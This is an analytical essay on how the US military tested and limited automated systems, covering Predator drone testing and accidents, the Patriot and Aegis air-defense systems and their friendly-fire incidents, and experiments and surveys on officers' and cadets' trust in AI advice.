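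The Predator's poor test result and its successful use are compatible, as DOT&E pointed out. Crews in the field knew what the aircraft could not do, so they kept it on the ground in bad weather and worked around its other faults. These practical limits came from the crews' experience, not from a formal decision about the test results. They also depended on an enemy with weak air defenses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* reports that the Pentagon had lost about 20 Predators, most of them over enemy territory according to an Air Force official. Some of those may have crashed because of ice or engine trouble, but the operational test had left out the threats that could have destroyed the rest.

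By March 2009, serious accidents had destroyed 65 of the 195 Predators the Air Force had acquired since 1994, according to Pentagon figures in GCN (2009). The accident rate then fell. The Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* reports that Air Force drones had 13 accidents of the most serious class in fiscal 2011, or 3.83 per 100,000 flying hours. An Air Force analyst attributed the fall to better pilot training and changes to the aircraft. Newer drones also had backup systems like those of crewed aircraft. In addition, the Air Force had doubled the damage threshold for this class of accident to $2 million, which removed some accidents from the count.

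It is less clear that safety kept improving. Air Force Times gives drone accident rates of 3.58 for fiscal 2016 and 2.91 for fiscal 2023, when the rate for crewed aircraft was 1.18. The 2011 figure is based on only 13 accidents, so the true rate that year could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2.0 to 6.5.

### Landing by hand or by computer

The Air Force and the Army chose different ways to land similar aircraft. Rated pilots, officers who had trained on crewed aircraft, landed the Air Force's Predators by hand. The Army developed its own version, first called Sky Warrior and later Gray Eagle, for enlisted operators without that training. This version took off and landed automatically.

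In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, blamed many of the Air Force's Predator losses on its choice to land the drones manually. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009) quotes him as saying that the service had not budgeted for automatic landing even though it had lost a third of its Predators. His staff later corrected some of his figures, and news outlets reported them differently.

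The accident record supports only part of Young's criticism. In GCN's figures, 36% of the accidents (about 23 of the 65 lost aircraft) are attributed to human error, and 15% (about 10) happened during landing. A perfect automatic landing system would therefore have been worth having, but it would have saved only about 10 Predators. The "human error" category also doesn't show the role of the controls' design, which DOT&E had criticized.

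A direct comparison with the Army would need accident rates for both aircraft over the same years and on similar missions. General Atomics, which makes the Army's aircraft, reports in *Flight of the Gray Eagle* that it has made hundreds of thousands of automatic takeoffs and landings, but that total does not show how often accidents occurred. The Army's smaller Shadow also landed automatically, but DOT&E had found it unsuitable.

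The Air Force's defenders gave practical reasons for landing the Predator by hand. Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that no automatic landing system was available for it, that the one on the Global Hawk, a much larger Air Force drone, was too heavy, and that the Pentagon wanted as many aircraft over Iraq and Afghanistan as possible. The Air Force was keeping 35 patrols in the air at once, years before the Army's version would be ready. It had also moved landing crews close to the runways, because pilots in the United States saw the aircraft respond only after a delay.

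None of these reasons was that pilots landed more safely than software. An evidence-based limit on automation would have required a trial comparing the two methods, which the Air Force could have run. If one in 1,000 manual landings ended in a serious accident, then by the 3/n rule, 3,000 automatic landings without one would have shown with 95% confidence that the software was no worse. If flights lasted about 20 hours, 35 continuous patrols required 42 landings a day, so a tenth of the fleet would have made 3,000 landings in about two years.

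Pilots' identity explains the rule about who could fly drones better than it explains the lack of automatic landing. The Global Hawk landed itself, so the Air Force had no general objection to automatic landing. The requirement for rated pilots is more suspicious. Rafnson (2010), a student at the Air Force's staff college, argued that officers should keep flying drones partly because drones would "continue to replace today's manned aircraft" and pilots had to think about their own futures. He also argued that Air Force drones flew more complicated missions, a claim testers could have checked by giving the same missions to enlisted crews. Rafnson stated the career interest openly, but one student's paper cannot show what the whole service believed.

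### What ground controllers trusted

Troops who call in air strikes have a different interest from pilots, since a mistake may kill them. Macdonald and Schneider's *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* found that these troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones for close support. They were most concerned about drones when friendly troops were very near the target. Part of the reason was that a drone's camera gives a sharp but narrow view, while a pilot overhead can look around (CNAS 2018). Some troops also thought that a distant crew cared less about them.

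The findings quickly drew objections. Jonathan Askonas and a co-author named Howard complained in War on the Rocks that the troops quoted had not described any experience with drones, and that it was unclear how many had ever called in a drone strike. The troops' distrust might have reflected the drones' reputation more than their performance. Another reply there cited the heavy demand for Predators and Reapers during the battle for Raqqa in Syria, when other aircraft were available.

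A commander may request a Reaper because it can stay overhead for most of a day and still want a piloted jet when the enemy is 100 meters away, so demand for Reapers at Raqqa does not settle whether commanders prefer drones to piloted jets. CNAS disputed the conclusion that the United States should reconsider its investment in robotic weapons, since better cameras could fix the drones' narrow view. Macdonald and Schneider (2018) note in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* that discussion of these weapons often focuses on their capabilities.

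An operational test can measure trust. Testers could randomly assign controllers to crewed aircraft or drones in the same exercise, then compare errors, delays and willingness to approve a strike. If the drones did just as well but controllers kept refusing them, the drones' reputation would be the likely cause. The results would not transfer directly to autonomous weapons, because a Reaper still has a human pilot and the controllers were judging how far away that pilot was, rather than whether software should choose the target.

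### Did resistance improve the tests?

Resistance to drones did not noticeably improve the Predator's testing. If pilots had used the test to obstruct the drone, the Air Force's own testers should have been harsher than DOT&E, but they were more lenient. The Air Force had also bought its planned fleet before anyone could act on the test results. The Navy's carrier drone suggests that a service can protect pilots' roles without failing a drone in testing, by changing what the drone is for. A tanker that refuels piloted jets does not threaten any pilot's career.

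The independence of the testing office is the predictor with the clearest support. Two offices watched the same Predator flights, and DOT&E, the one outside the service, reported that the aircraft had missed its requirements. But DOT&E had no power to delay the Predator and no access to the missile trials. People had also reported the main faults for years without getting them fixed, so a service that tolerates bad news does not necessarily act on it.

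As expected, trust in operators predicted that a service would limit automation, but it did not predict that the service would test whether the limit made flying safer. The evidence on how realistic the trials were and how quickly drones were fielded is consistent with weak testing. War explains much of this, because commanders wanted surveillance immediately and even a flawed Predator could provide some.

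The absence of a crew probably lowered the standard for testing as well. A Pentagon briefing archived by the Federation of American Scientists called drones "attritable", meaning that the services could accept losing some, especially when the alternative was losing an aircrew. Accepting such losses is sensible for a reconnaissance drone that crashes in a desert, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much to test an armed one, because the harm its missiles may do doesn't depend on the aircraft's price.

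## Why did the US Army and Navy run similar automated air defenses differently?

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defense systems that find, identify and shoot down aircraft and missiles, and can fire without a crew's decision. Both entered service in the 1980s. In the late 1960s, the Pentagon studied whether one system could serve both services and concluded that "complete commonality was not practical", according to *Trust in the Machine* by Montgomery (2019), a Navy officer.

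The Army came to run Patriot in automatic mode by default, while the Navy kept a person in charge of firing Aegis's missiles. Few cases come as close to a controlled comparison of how two services limit the same kind of machine.

### From manual identification to automatic fire

Both systems follow each object on radar as a "track". They identify it partly through identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) matched the two systems' operating modes, which range from manual to automatic.

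| What the system does | Patriot's name for it | Aegis's name for it | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays a track | Manual identification | Manual identification | Decides whether it is friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Labels the track by its position, speed and signals | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | Monitors the labels |
| Picks out threatening targets | Semiautomatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Decides whether to fire |
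| Fires at targets that meet set criteria | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Can stop the engagement |

The two systems are similar but not identical. An Aegis "doctrine" is a set of if-then rules that the crew writes before a deployment, based on features such as a track's range, altitude, speed and IFF reply. The crew can rewrite these rules to suit the threats in each region.

The Army's Patriot has a cruder automatic mode than its Navy counterpart. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which a crew can influence an engagement. *Patriot Wars* traces it to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear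 strike, but Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly.

### How each service used its system

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed this after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, and Patriot seemed to have done well. By 2002 the Army's manual made automatic engagement the default. After the war the Army also reduced its operators' training and the experience level of its crews. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that their skill at tracking aircraft had "atrophied".

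On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The launchers won't work until someone turns the Fire Inhibit Switch with a key. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators, who gave two reasons for these precautions. They believed the decision to kill belonged to the ship's captain. They also distrusted the system, partly because they found it hard to predict how its rules would interact and partly because coasts and weather can make radar show objects that aren't there.

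The Navy taught this distrust of equipment. Its 1991 training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned that IFF equipment might well be "functioning improperly". But this distrust did not always mean holding fire, because the manual also told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could make this mistake, but the Army had not fixed the problem or covered it in training.

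Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt. One pilot said afterward that it was "one radar they can't target us with any more".

After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered launchers into standby so that someone could take a second look before a launch, but they left the system in automatic mode. About a week after the F-16 incident, interference between radars created a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, and a battery in automatic mode fired. There was no missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker found a Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it and killed the pilot. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the battery's mode or forgot it under pressure. The standby order was an operating limit that depended on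 the officer remembering that mode.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, went further and barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This was the strictest limit anyone placed on Patriot, and it was imposed by a service whose pilots had to fly within the system's range. Missile attacks often leave no time to ask for permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017.

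### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, considered Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged at least eight of those engagements successful. The board found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents.

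Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Communications were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone" and might not know what other radars saw. Largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days.

Friendly flights so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a low error rate could have made most of Patriot's missile warnings false. If its software had recognized all nine missiles but mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on 0.1% of sorties, it would have produced 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 82% of its missile warnings would have been wrong. An operator who believed every warning would therefore have done very badly over Iraq, though the same approach would work well against a mass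 attack.

The true rate of shootdowns was far lower, at two in 41,000 sorties. But by the 3/n rule, testers would need about 61,500 friendly flights without an error to show that the rate was that low. The board wanted operators to have more control and recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would reduce the damage without anyone having to prove that the software was that reliable.

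### Why crews trusted Patriot

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked Hawley's laboratory why operators had shown what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports what his team found in the accident inquiries, interviews and training sessions. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

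Hawley traced automation bias, usually described as a weakness of the individual operator, to decisions that others had made years earlier. Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to crews without checking whether crews could handle it. Test reports of misclassified tracks did not reach the people who wrote the training. Instructors drilled routines, and units rated crews on how well they performed them. Inexperienced soldiers then filled key positions. Investigators summed up the resulting culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

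Requiring an operator's approval did not prevent identification errors from leading to shots. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and an operator confirmed a shot at a misidentified track. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Accident inquiries are weaker evidence of automation bias than experiments because investigators know the outcome. But in an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had already warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode, without effect. After the 2003 incidents, a specialist on the Army's inquiry told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This is Hawley's own account, and he acknowledges that his field can predict the kinds of error that will occur much better than their number or timing.

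### What the Army changed

The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added a layer of oversight to firing decisions, included situations like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators how to question the system's labels. It also tried a Fire Coordination Center, which resembled the combat information center of an Aegis ship. Until then, two people in a van had conducted engagements.

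In 2005 and 2006, a unit trained for an operational test of the new center and revised software. Hawley's team saw the unit complete its training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", and testers rewrote events to work around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley says his team then came under enormous pressure to approve the software on the promise of later fixes.

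Army rules contributed to the problem. The program manager had to submit a plan to correct any hardware or software fault found in a test, but if the test revealed poor training, the Army's independent evaluator could inform the training command but not require a plan.

Although the Army had copied the Navy's control room, by 2017 it had not lengthened training substantially, and its personnel system continued to reassign operators before they became expert. In operational tests, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

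### When the crew is wrong

The Navy's way of working did not prevent a much deadlier mistake. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. They had reported that it was descending and sending a military IFF signal, but the ship's computer records showed that it was climbing and sending a civilian one.

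According to investigators, the captain decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of a possible threat. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. The frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, had a less advanced radar, but its captain correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat. Unlike the first captain, he was not in a gunfight, which suggests that stress and expectation mattered more than radar quality.

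A human check on a machine adds some errors and removes others. Let e be the probability that the machine mislabels a track, c the probability that the crew corrects a wrong label, and w the probability that the crew rejects a right one. The machine alone makes errors at rate e. With the crew's check the rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The crew's check reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w, where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors the crew catches, and w is the share of correct labels the crew rejects. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the crew catches 90% of its mistakes, the crew must reject fewer than about 0.9% of correct labels. If the machine's error rate falls to 0.1%, that limit falls to about 0.09%. A human check becomes harder to justify as the machine improves, unless the crew improves too. The calculation weights all errors equally,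 but a service may reasonably accept more missed threats to avoid shooting down one airliner.

The Navy's key switch would probably have prevented an accident like the F/A-18's, because the system cannot fire on a false track until a person turns the key. But the switch offers no protection when the people holding the key mistakenly believe they are under attack.

In a similar incident in the Red Sea on December 22, 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. The carrier's group had just shot down two cruise missiles and two drones. The *Gettysburg* had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed rushed training and failed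 equipment, among other causes.

According to The Washington Times (2025), the IFF system on USS Gettysburg was malfunctioning, and the sailors who had just come on watch did not know it. The Navy had been teaching sailors to expect this fault since at least 1991. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Investigators also found a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge one another's assumptions firmly enough. Having several people check a track adds little protection if none of them objects. Deck crews on carriers, by contrast, expect even junior sailors to speak up.

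### Does culture explain the difference?

Montgomery's explanation is partly cultural. Navy law and custom place authority and blame on the captain, who therefore wants to make the decision. Patriot crews were more junior and had a narrower job.

In 1984 the Army told crews to stay out of automatic mode, and by 2002 it told them to start there. A lasting Army culture cannot explain both instructions. Builder's description of the services would also have led one to expect the opposite, since he thought the Army valued its soldiers' skill above new equipment. Between the two instructions, the target changed from aircraft to ballistic missiles, and the Army's opinion of Patriot changed after 1991. If culture mattered, it was the culture of the air defense branch, formed largely by Patriot's apparent success in 1991.

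The services' different tasks explain much of the remaining difference. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at under ten seconds, while a British inquiry put it at about a minute. Both are much shorter than the time the *Vincennes* crew had. A cruiser also has room for a large team, and its captain may be patrolling in peacetime, when shooting at the wrong aircraft could start a war. A Patriot crew in 2003 knew that it was at war and which missiles to expect. Patriot crews also had fewer intermediate settings to choose from, because the system's automatic mode was nearly all-or-none.

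Short deadlines are a reason to use automatic fire against ballistic missiles, but they don't explain the Army's rote drills, inexperienced crews or failure to tell operators about known faults. If anything, a crew with ten seconds to decide has more need to know beforehand which mistakes the machine tends to make.

The accident record doesn't show which approach is safer. In the cases described here, each system shot down two wrong aircraft, killing three people with Patriot and 290 with Aegis, but nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each system tracked without incident. Patriot's error rate in the 2003 war also depends on which incidents are counted. Hawley reports that two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18%. Others report three of 12, or 25%, because they include the F-16 incident, in which Patriot never fired. With so few engagements, Hawley's figures are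 consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

Aegis ships that defend against ballistic missiles offer a better test, because they belong to the Navy but share Patriot's main task. If their crews rely on automatic fire as readily as Patriot crews did, the task is a more likely explanation than culture. Culture is more likely if the crews still insist on a human decision when they have just as little time.

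### Ding's explanation: how the software was bought

In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that the important decisions came long before any crew operated the systems. He blames the Pentagon's usual way of buying software, which engineers call the waterfall model, rather than normal accidents or unreliable organizations. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and users try it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

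Ding describes three ways accidents can result when designers rarely meet users. The designers produce confusing controls and displays. They also fail to learn how crews will really use the system, so some dangers stay hidden. And when tests or early use reveal a fault, it may be too late or too costly to fix.

The Patriot failure of February 1991 illustrates the gap between designers and users. An Iraqi Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers, more than a third of all the Americans killed in the war by Ding's account. The 1992 General Accounting Office report, which The Register (2004) reproduced in part, attributed the failure to a timing error in the weapons control computer's software that made tracking less accurate the longer the computer ran.

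A small clock error can grow into a large miss that a test lasting one afternoon would not reveal. If a clock loses one millionth of a second every second, it is 0.03 seconds slow after eight hours, and a missile traveling at 1,700 meters per second is about 50 meters from the position the computer calculates. After 100 hours the gap is about 610 meters.

Specialists already knew about Patriot's timing error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A rule to restart the computer every few hours would have been an effective operating limit. It required only asking crews how long they left the system on, or telling them why that mattered. Ding therefore goes too far in concluding that a better Army culture could not have prevented the deaths.

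Ding's evidence on the *Vincennes* is stronger. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier systems in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued for a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and ended up screaming at his boss about it. Without that display, sailors in combat had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

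The system may also have switched the airliner's track number without alerting anyone. By one reconstruction, when the crew asked about the old number, Aegis had already reassigned it to a Navy jet that was landing on a carrier. That would explain why several people reported that the airliner was descending. The ship's data were correct but easy to misread in a hurry. Ding notes that the official investigation mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

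The argument also applies beyond air defense. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen steering had confused the crew, and the Navy had not consulted its own experts on human factors when it modernized the system. Sailors surveyed afterward overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

The evacuation of Kabul in 2021 is the contrasting case. The Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house developer, which builds tools in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the surge of flights overloaded the software, the team repaired it within 12 hours with help from people in the air operations center. The example is encouraging, but it involved no weapons and only one operation, which lasted 17 days.

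Ding's account better explains why both services had accidents than why they ran their systems differently, because both bought their software by the waterfall model. He also chose three accidents from a period when the Pentagon bought most of its software this way, so they can't show that the method raises the risk. That would require comparing accident rates across many systems, including waterfall systems that never had a serious accident. The *Gettysburg* shootdown fits his theory less well, since the reported causes include a shift change, too little training with the carrier group and sailors who didn't speak up. But he warns that military investigators tend not to examine a system's design.

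### Is listening to users a cultural trait?

Some of the factors Ding describes are cultural, though he uses other terms for them. He observes that senior procurement officials "grew up with" the waterfall model and may not invest in an acquisition culture that supports anything else. He also describes non-cultural factors, such as established contractors profiting from long programs with fixed requirements, which would lead them to resist change whatever officers believed.

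Jaffe and Hawley both gave expert advice early enough, but neither had the power to make anyone act on it. Jaffe spoke up while RCA was still developing Aegis, and Hawley warned about the automatic mode 11 years before the shootdowns. Changing the procurement rules would have brought in more such advice, but a lack of early advice was not the problem in either case. Both men were in much the same position as the low-ranking testers whom the research on dangerous technology warns about.

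The trait does not seem to belong to whole services. The Navy taught Aegis crews to doubt their equipment, but it also installed the *McCain*'s touch screens without asking its own specialists. The Air Force created Kessel Run after an earlier program for the same kind of planning software had gone a decade with little user contact. Researchers could compare program offices under the same contract rules, recording how early each brings in users and how many of the users' objections change the design. Large differences would be hard to attribute to the rules.

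## What do surveys of officers and cadets show about trust in machines?

Investigators inferred the Patriot crews' trust in automation from what went wrong in 2003. Researchers can also measure such trust before an accident by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they take it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did this with future US Army officers.

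### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in a study, 45% of the 529 invited from a compulsory course. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures, they had seven or ten seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and the cadet could change their answer.

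The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
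| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| ...when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| ...when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Unlike the public, cadets paid attention to whether the adviser had been tested. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. The description of the testing didn't help cadets judge the advice, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random whether or not the adviser had been tested. A poor test may therefore easily mislead officers who respect test results.

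Kahn and colleagues think military education probably made the cadets better judges of advice, though they say they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, cadets still followed the AI less often when it was wrong, about 8% of the time compared with about 18% for the public. But knowledge of AI did not predict who made this mistake, which counts against the idea that AI education prevents it. The groups also differed in nationality, in how they were selected and in the year they took part.

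The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI adviser, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and left nothing to reject.

### What senior officers trust and what they support

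Most cadets are decades away from deciding which weapons the Army fields. In October 2023, Lushenko studied officers closer to those decisions, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The sample included nearly 100 officers, according to Brookings' *Trust but verify*, and was not representative of their services.

The study was a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented cases that differ in several features at once so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one point on the original scale equals 0.25.

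The number of civilian casualties affected trust most. The highest number lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, more than a full step. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. International regulation raised it by about 0.1 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much. Trust did not clearly depend on which other countries used the technology.

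The description gave these officers the precision and the casualties, but someone in a real program would have to determine them. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. Showing that would take about 60 error-free trials by the 3/n rule. The nine features did not include testing, so the results do not show whether that officer would have waited for those trials.

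In the same month, Lushenko ran a second experiment at the two colleges, which he describes in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He varied the level of decision (tactical or strategic) and the type of oversight (human or machine). A baseline group read a description without these details. Compared with that group, trust in strategic uses was 18.8% lower under machine oversight and 10.5% lower under human oversight.

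Officers supported tactical weapons under machine oversight more than they trusted them, and support for adopting them was about 6.5% above the baseline. Lushenko suggests that officers expect such weapons to shorten the time between finding and striking a target, and may feel obliged to accept the kind of war their services are planning. Officers who feared falling behind other countries tended to trust the technology more. That fear may not be the cause, since telling officers in the conjoint experiment that China or Russia had the technology did not raise their trust.

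Some officers who don't trust a weapon may still favor buying it because they expect years of trials before anyone uses it. Others may want it in the field at once because an enemy will have one. Lushenko himself calls for more testing, but he did not ask the officers which view they held.

### Comparisons between services and countries

In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, which trains future officers of all three Australian services (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020). They asked how willing the cadets would be to deploy in a team with robots at four levels of autonomy. When the robot could use force by preprogrammed rules in a predefined area, 51.7% were at least somewhat willing.

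Fewer would accept a fully autonomous robot. In the Navy, 41.9% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, as were 48.2% in the Army and 50% in the Air Force. Galliott and Wyatt say a majority would refuse, but the average weighted by group size is about 47%.

The gap between the Navy and the Air Force is weak evidence of a cultural difference. With samples of this size, a gap at least as large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. It also conflicts with Builder's description of an air force devoted to advanced technology, although he was describing the American one. Culture could be used to explain a gap in either direction, since future pilots might favor advanced technology or see the robot as a rival. Galliott and Wyatt note that the cadets had so far trained mostly together, so service culture alone could not account for their answers. Some of the difference may have existed before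 they enlisted, if the services attract different people.

Comparisons between countries are even less precise, because researchers asked different questions. Lushenko cites a 2025 study that found senior British officers' attitudes depended on much the same considerations as the Americans'. Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025. Many wrote that they would rely on an AI system's picture of the battlefield only if the system was sufficiently tested and they knew how it worked.

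The Finnish officers were less keen on limits. By the autumn of 2025, most of those who commented opposed confining AI to routine tasks because they thought this would give the adversary the advantage. Officers can therefore want proof and still want few restrictions, and a survey with questions only about "trust" or "caution" would not separate the two. The change came within two years, which is fast for a military culture. It may reflect the threat from Russia, new technology or a different class of students.

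### From opinions to behavior

People do not always act on the opinions they give in a survey. In August and September 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had two groups of Australian cadets, one of 54 and one of 27, play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, 2026). In each filmed scene, a stranger appeared, and the cadets decided whether to shoot. Some scenes had labels like those an AI system would add to the picture, and some of the labels were wrong.

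The labels had no significant effect on the decisions, even after the researchers blurred the films for the second group. In one set of scenes, the stranger held either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. When the film was clear and the stranger wore military clothing, cadets made the right decision about 94% of the time if the object was a rifle but only 32% if it was a camera, according to estimates from the study's statistical model. They therefore shot the person with the camera about two times in three, and a correct label made no measurable difference. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect. Cadets who ignore the machine's labels avoid automation bias, but they may also ignore a label that would have saved someone.

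Organizational culture is shared and sustained partly by promotion and punishment, so it differs from the opinions and laboratory behavior of individuals. Suppose every officer in a unit privately wants more trials but believes the commander wants speed. The unit would appear cautious in an anonymous survey but would still skip the trials. Cadets have also had little time to absorb a service's culture, while commanders have spent twenty years being promoted under it.

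Survey choices are also hypothetical, so an officer can demand near-perfect accuracy without missing a deadline or annoying a superior. Longer studies come somewhat closer to real work. For example, *Robots in the moral loop* studied 62 military cadets who worked for three months with a human or robot adviser in a command exercise, though nobody's career depended on fielding the robot.

### Does distrust lead to testing?

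Someone who distrusts a weapon can ask for a trial or stop using it. Galliott and Wyatt predict that a unit without trust in a robot is likely to "ignore, minimize, or leave behind" it, but their survey did not measure this. The troops who preferred crewed aircraft to drones for close support were likewise choosing a different aircraft rather than asking for a trial of the drone.

Distrust of the Mark 14 torpedo led many captains to switch off its magnetic exploder, while Admiral Lockwood ran his net test. Lockwood had the rank to order a test and the submarines to carry it out. A lieutenant who doubts a robot usually lacks the authority and resources to test it, so distrust among junior officers is more likely to leave equipment unused than to produce evidence about it. Disuse can also hide faults, because unused equipment generates no failure reports.

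None of these studies measured how long an officer would delay a weapon to test it better. The West Point experiment came closest, but the cadets did not have to give anything up to get the information about testing. Without such a trade-off, a survey cannot distinguish officers who would sacrifice something for evidence from those who merely approve of it.

### A survey to test the six predictors

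A better survey would make officers choose. They could field a drone now, after 30 trials without an error, or wait D months for 300 such trials, which would lower the upper bound on its error rate from about 10% to about 1%. Researchers would vary D at random and fit a curve to the share who wait:

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − bD)))

Here a measures how much officers value the extra evidence, and b measures how much they dislike each month of delay. Half of them would accept a delay of D = a/b months to get that evidence. If a is 2 and b is 0.25, that delay is eight months. About 88% would then choose the extra trials if there were no delay, and about 27% would if the delay were a year.

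The same choice can test each of the six predictors.

| Predictor | What researchers would vary or ask | What the prediction implies |
|---|---|---|
| Identity fit | Whether the drone supports or replaces the officer's own specialty | Officers demand a longer wait for a replacement and reject it more often after it passes |
| Treatment of people who report errors | What happened to the last person in the unit who reported a fault | Where that person suffered, fewer officers would report a failed trial |
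| Rank, careers and independence of testers | Who ran the first 30 trials, and who controls the respondent's promotion | Testers whose careers depend on the program accept its trials more readily |
| Trust in the operator or the system | Whether a person must approve each shot | Officers who trust operators insist on approval but do not necessarily wait longer |
| Habit of realistic trials | A choice between 300 trials on a clear range and 60 against jamming and decoys | Officers used to demanding exercises choose the 60 |
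| Speed against assurance | Whether the officer expects a war within a year | Services that protected tests in the past accept longer delays at the same level of threat |

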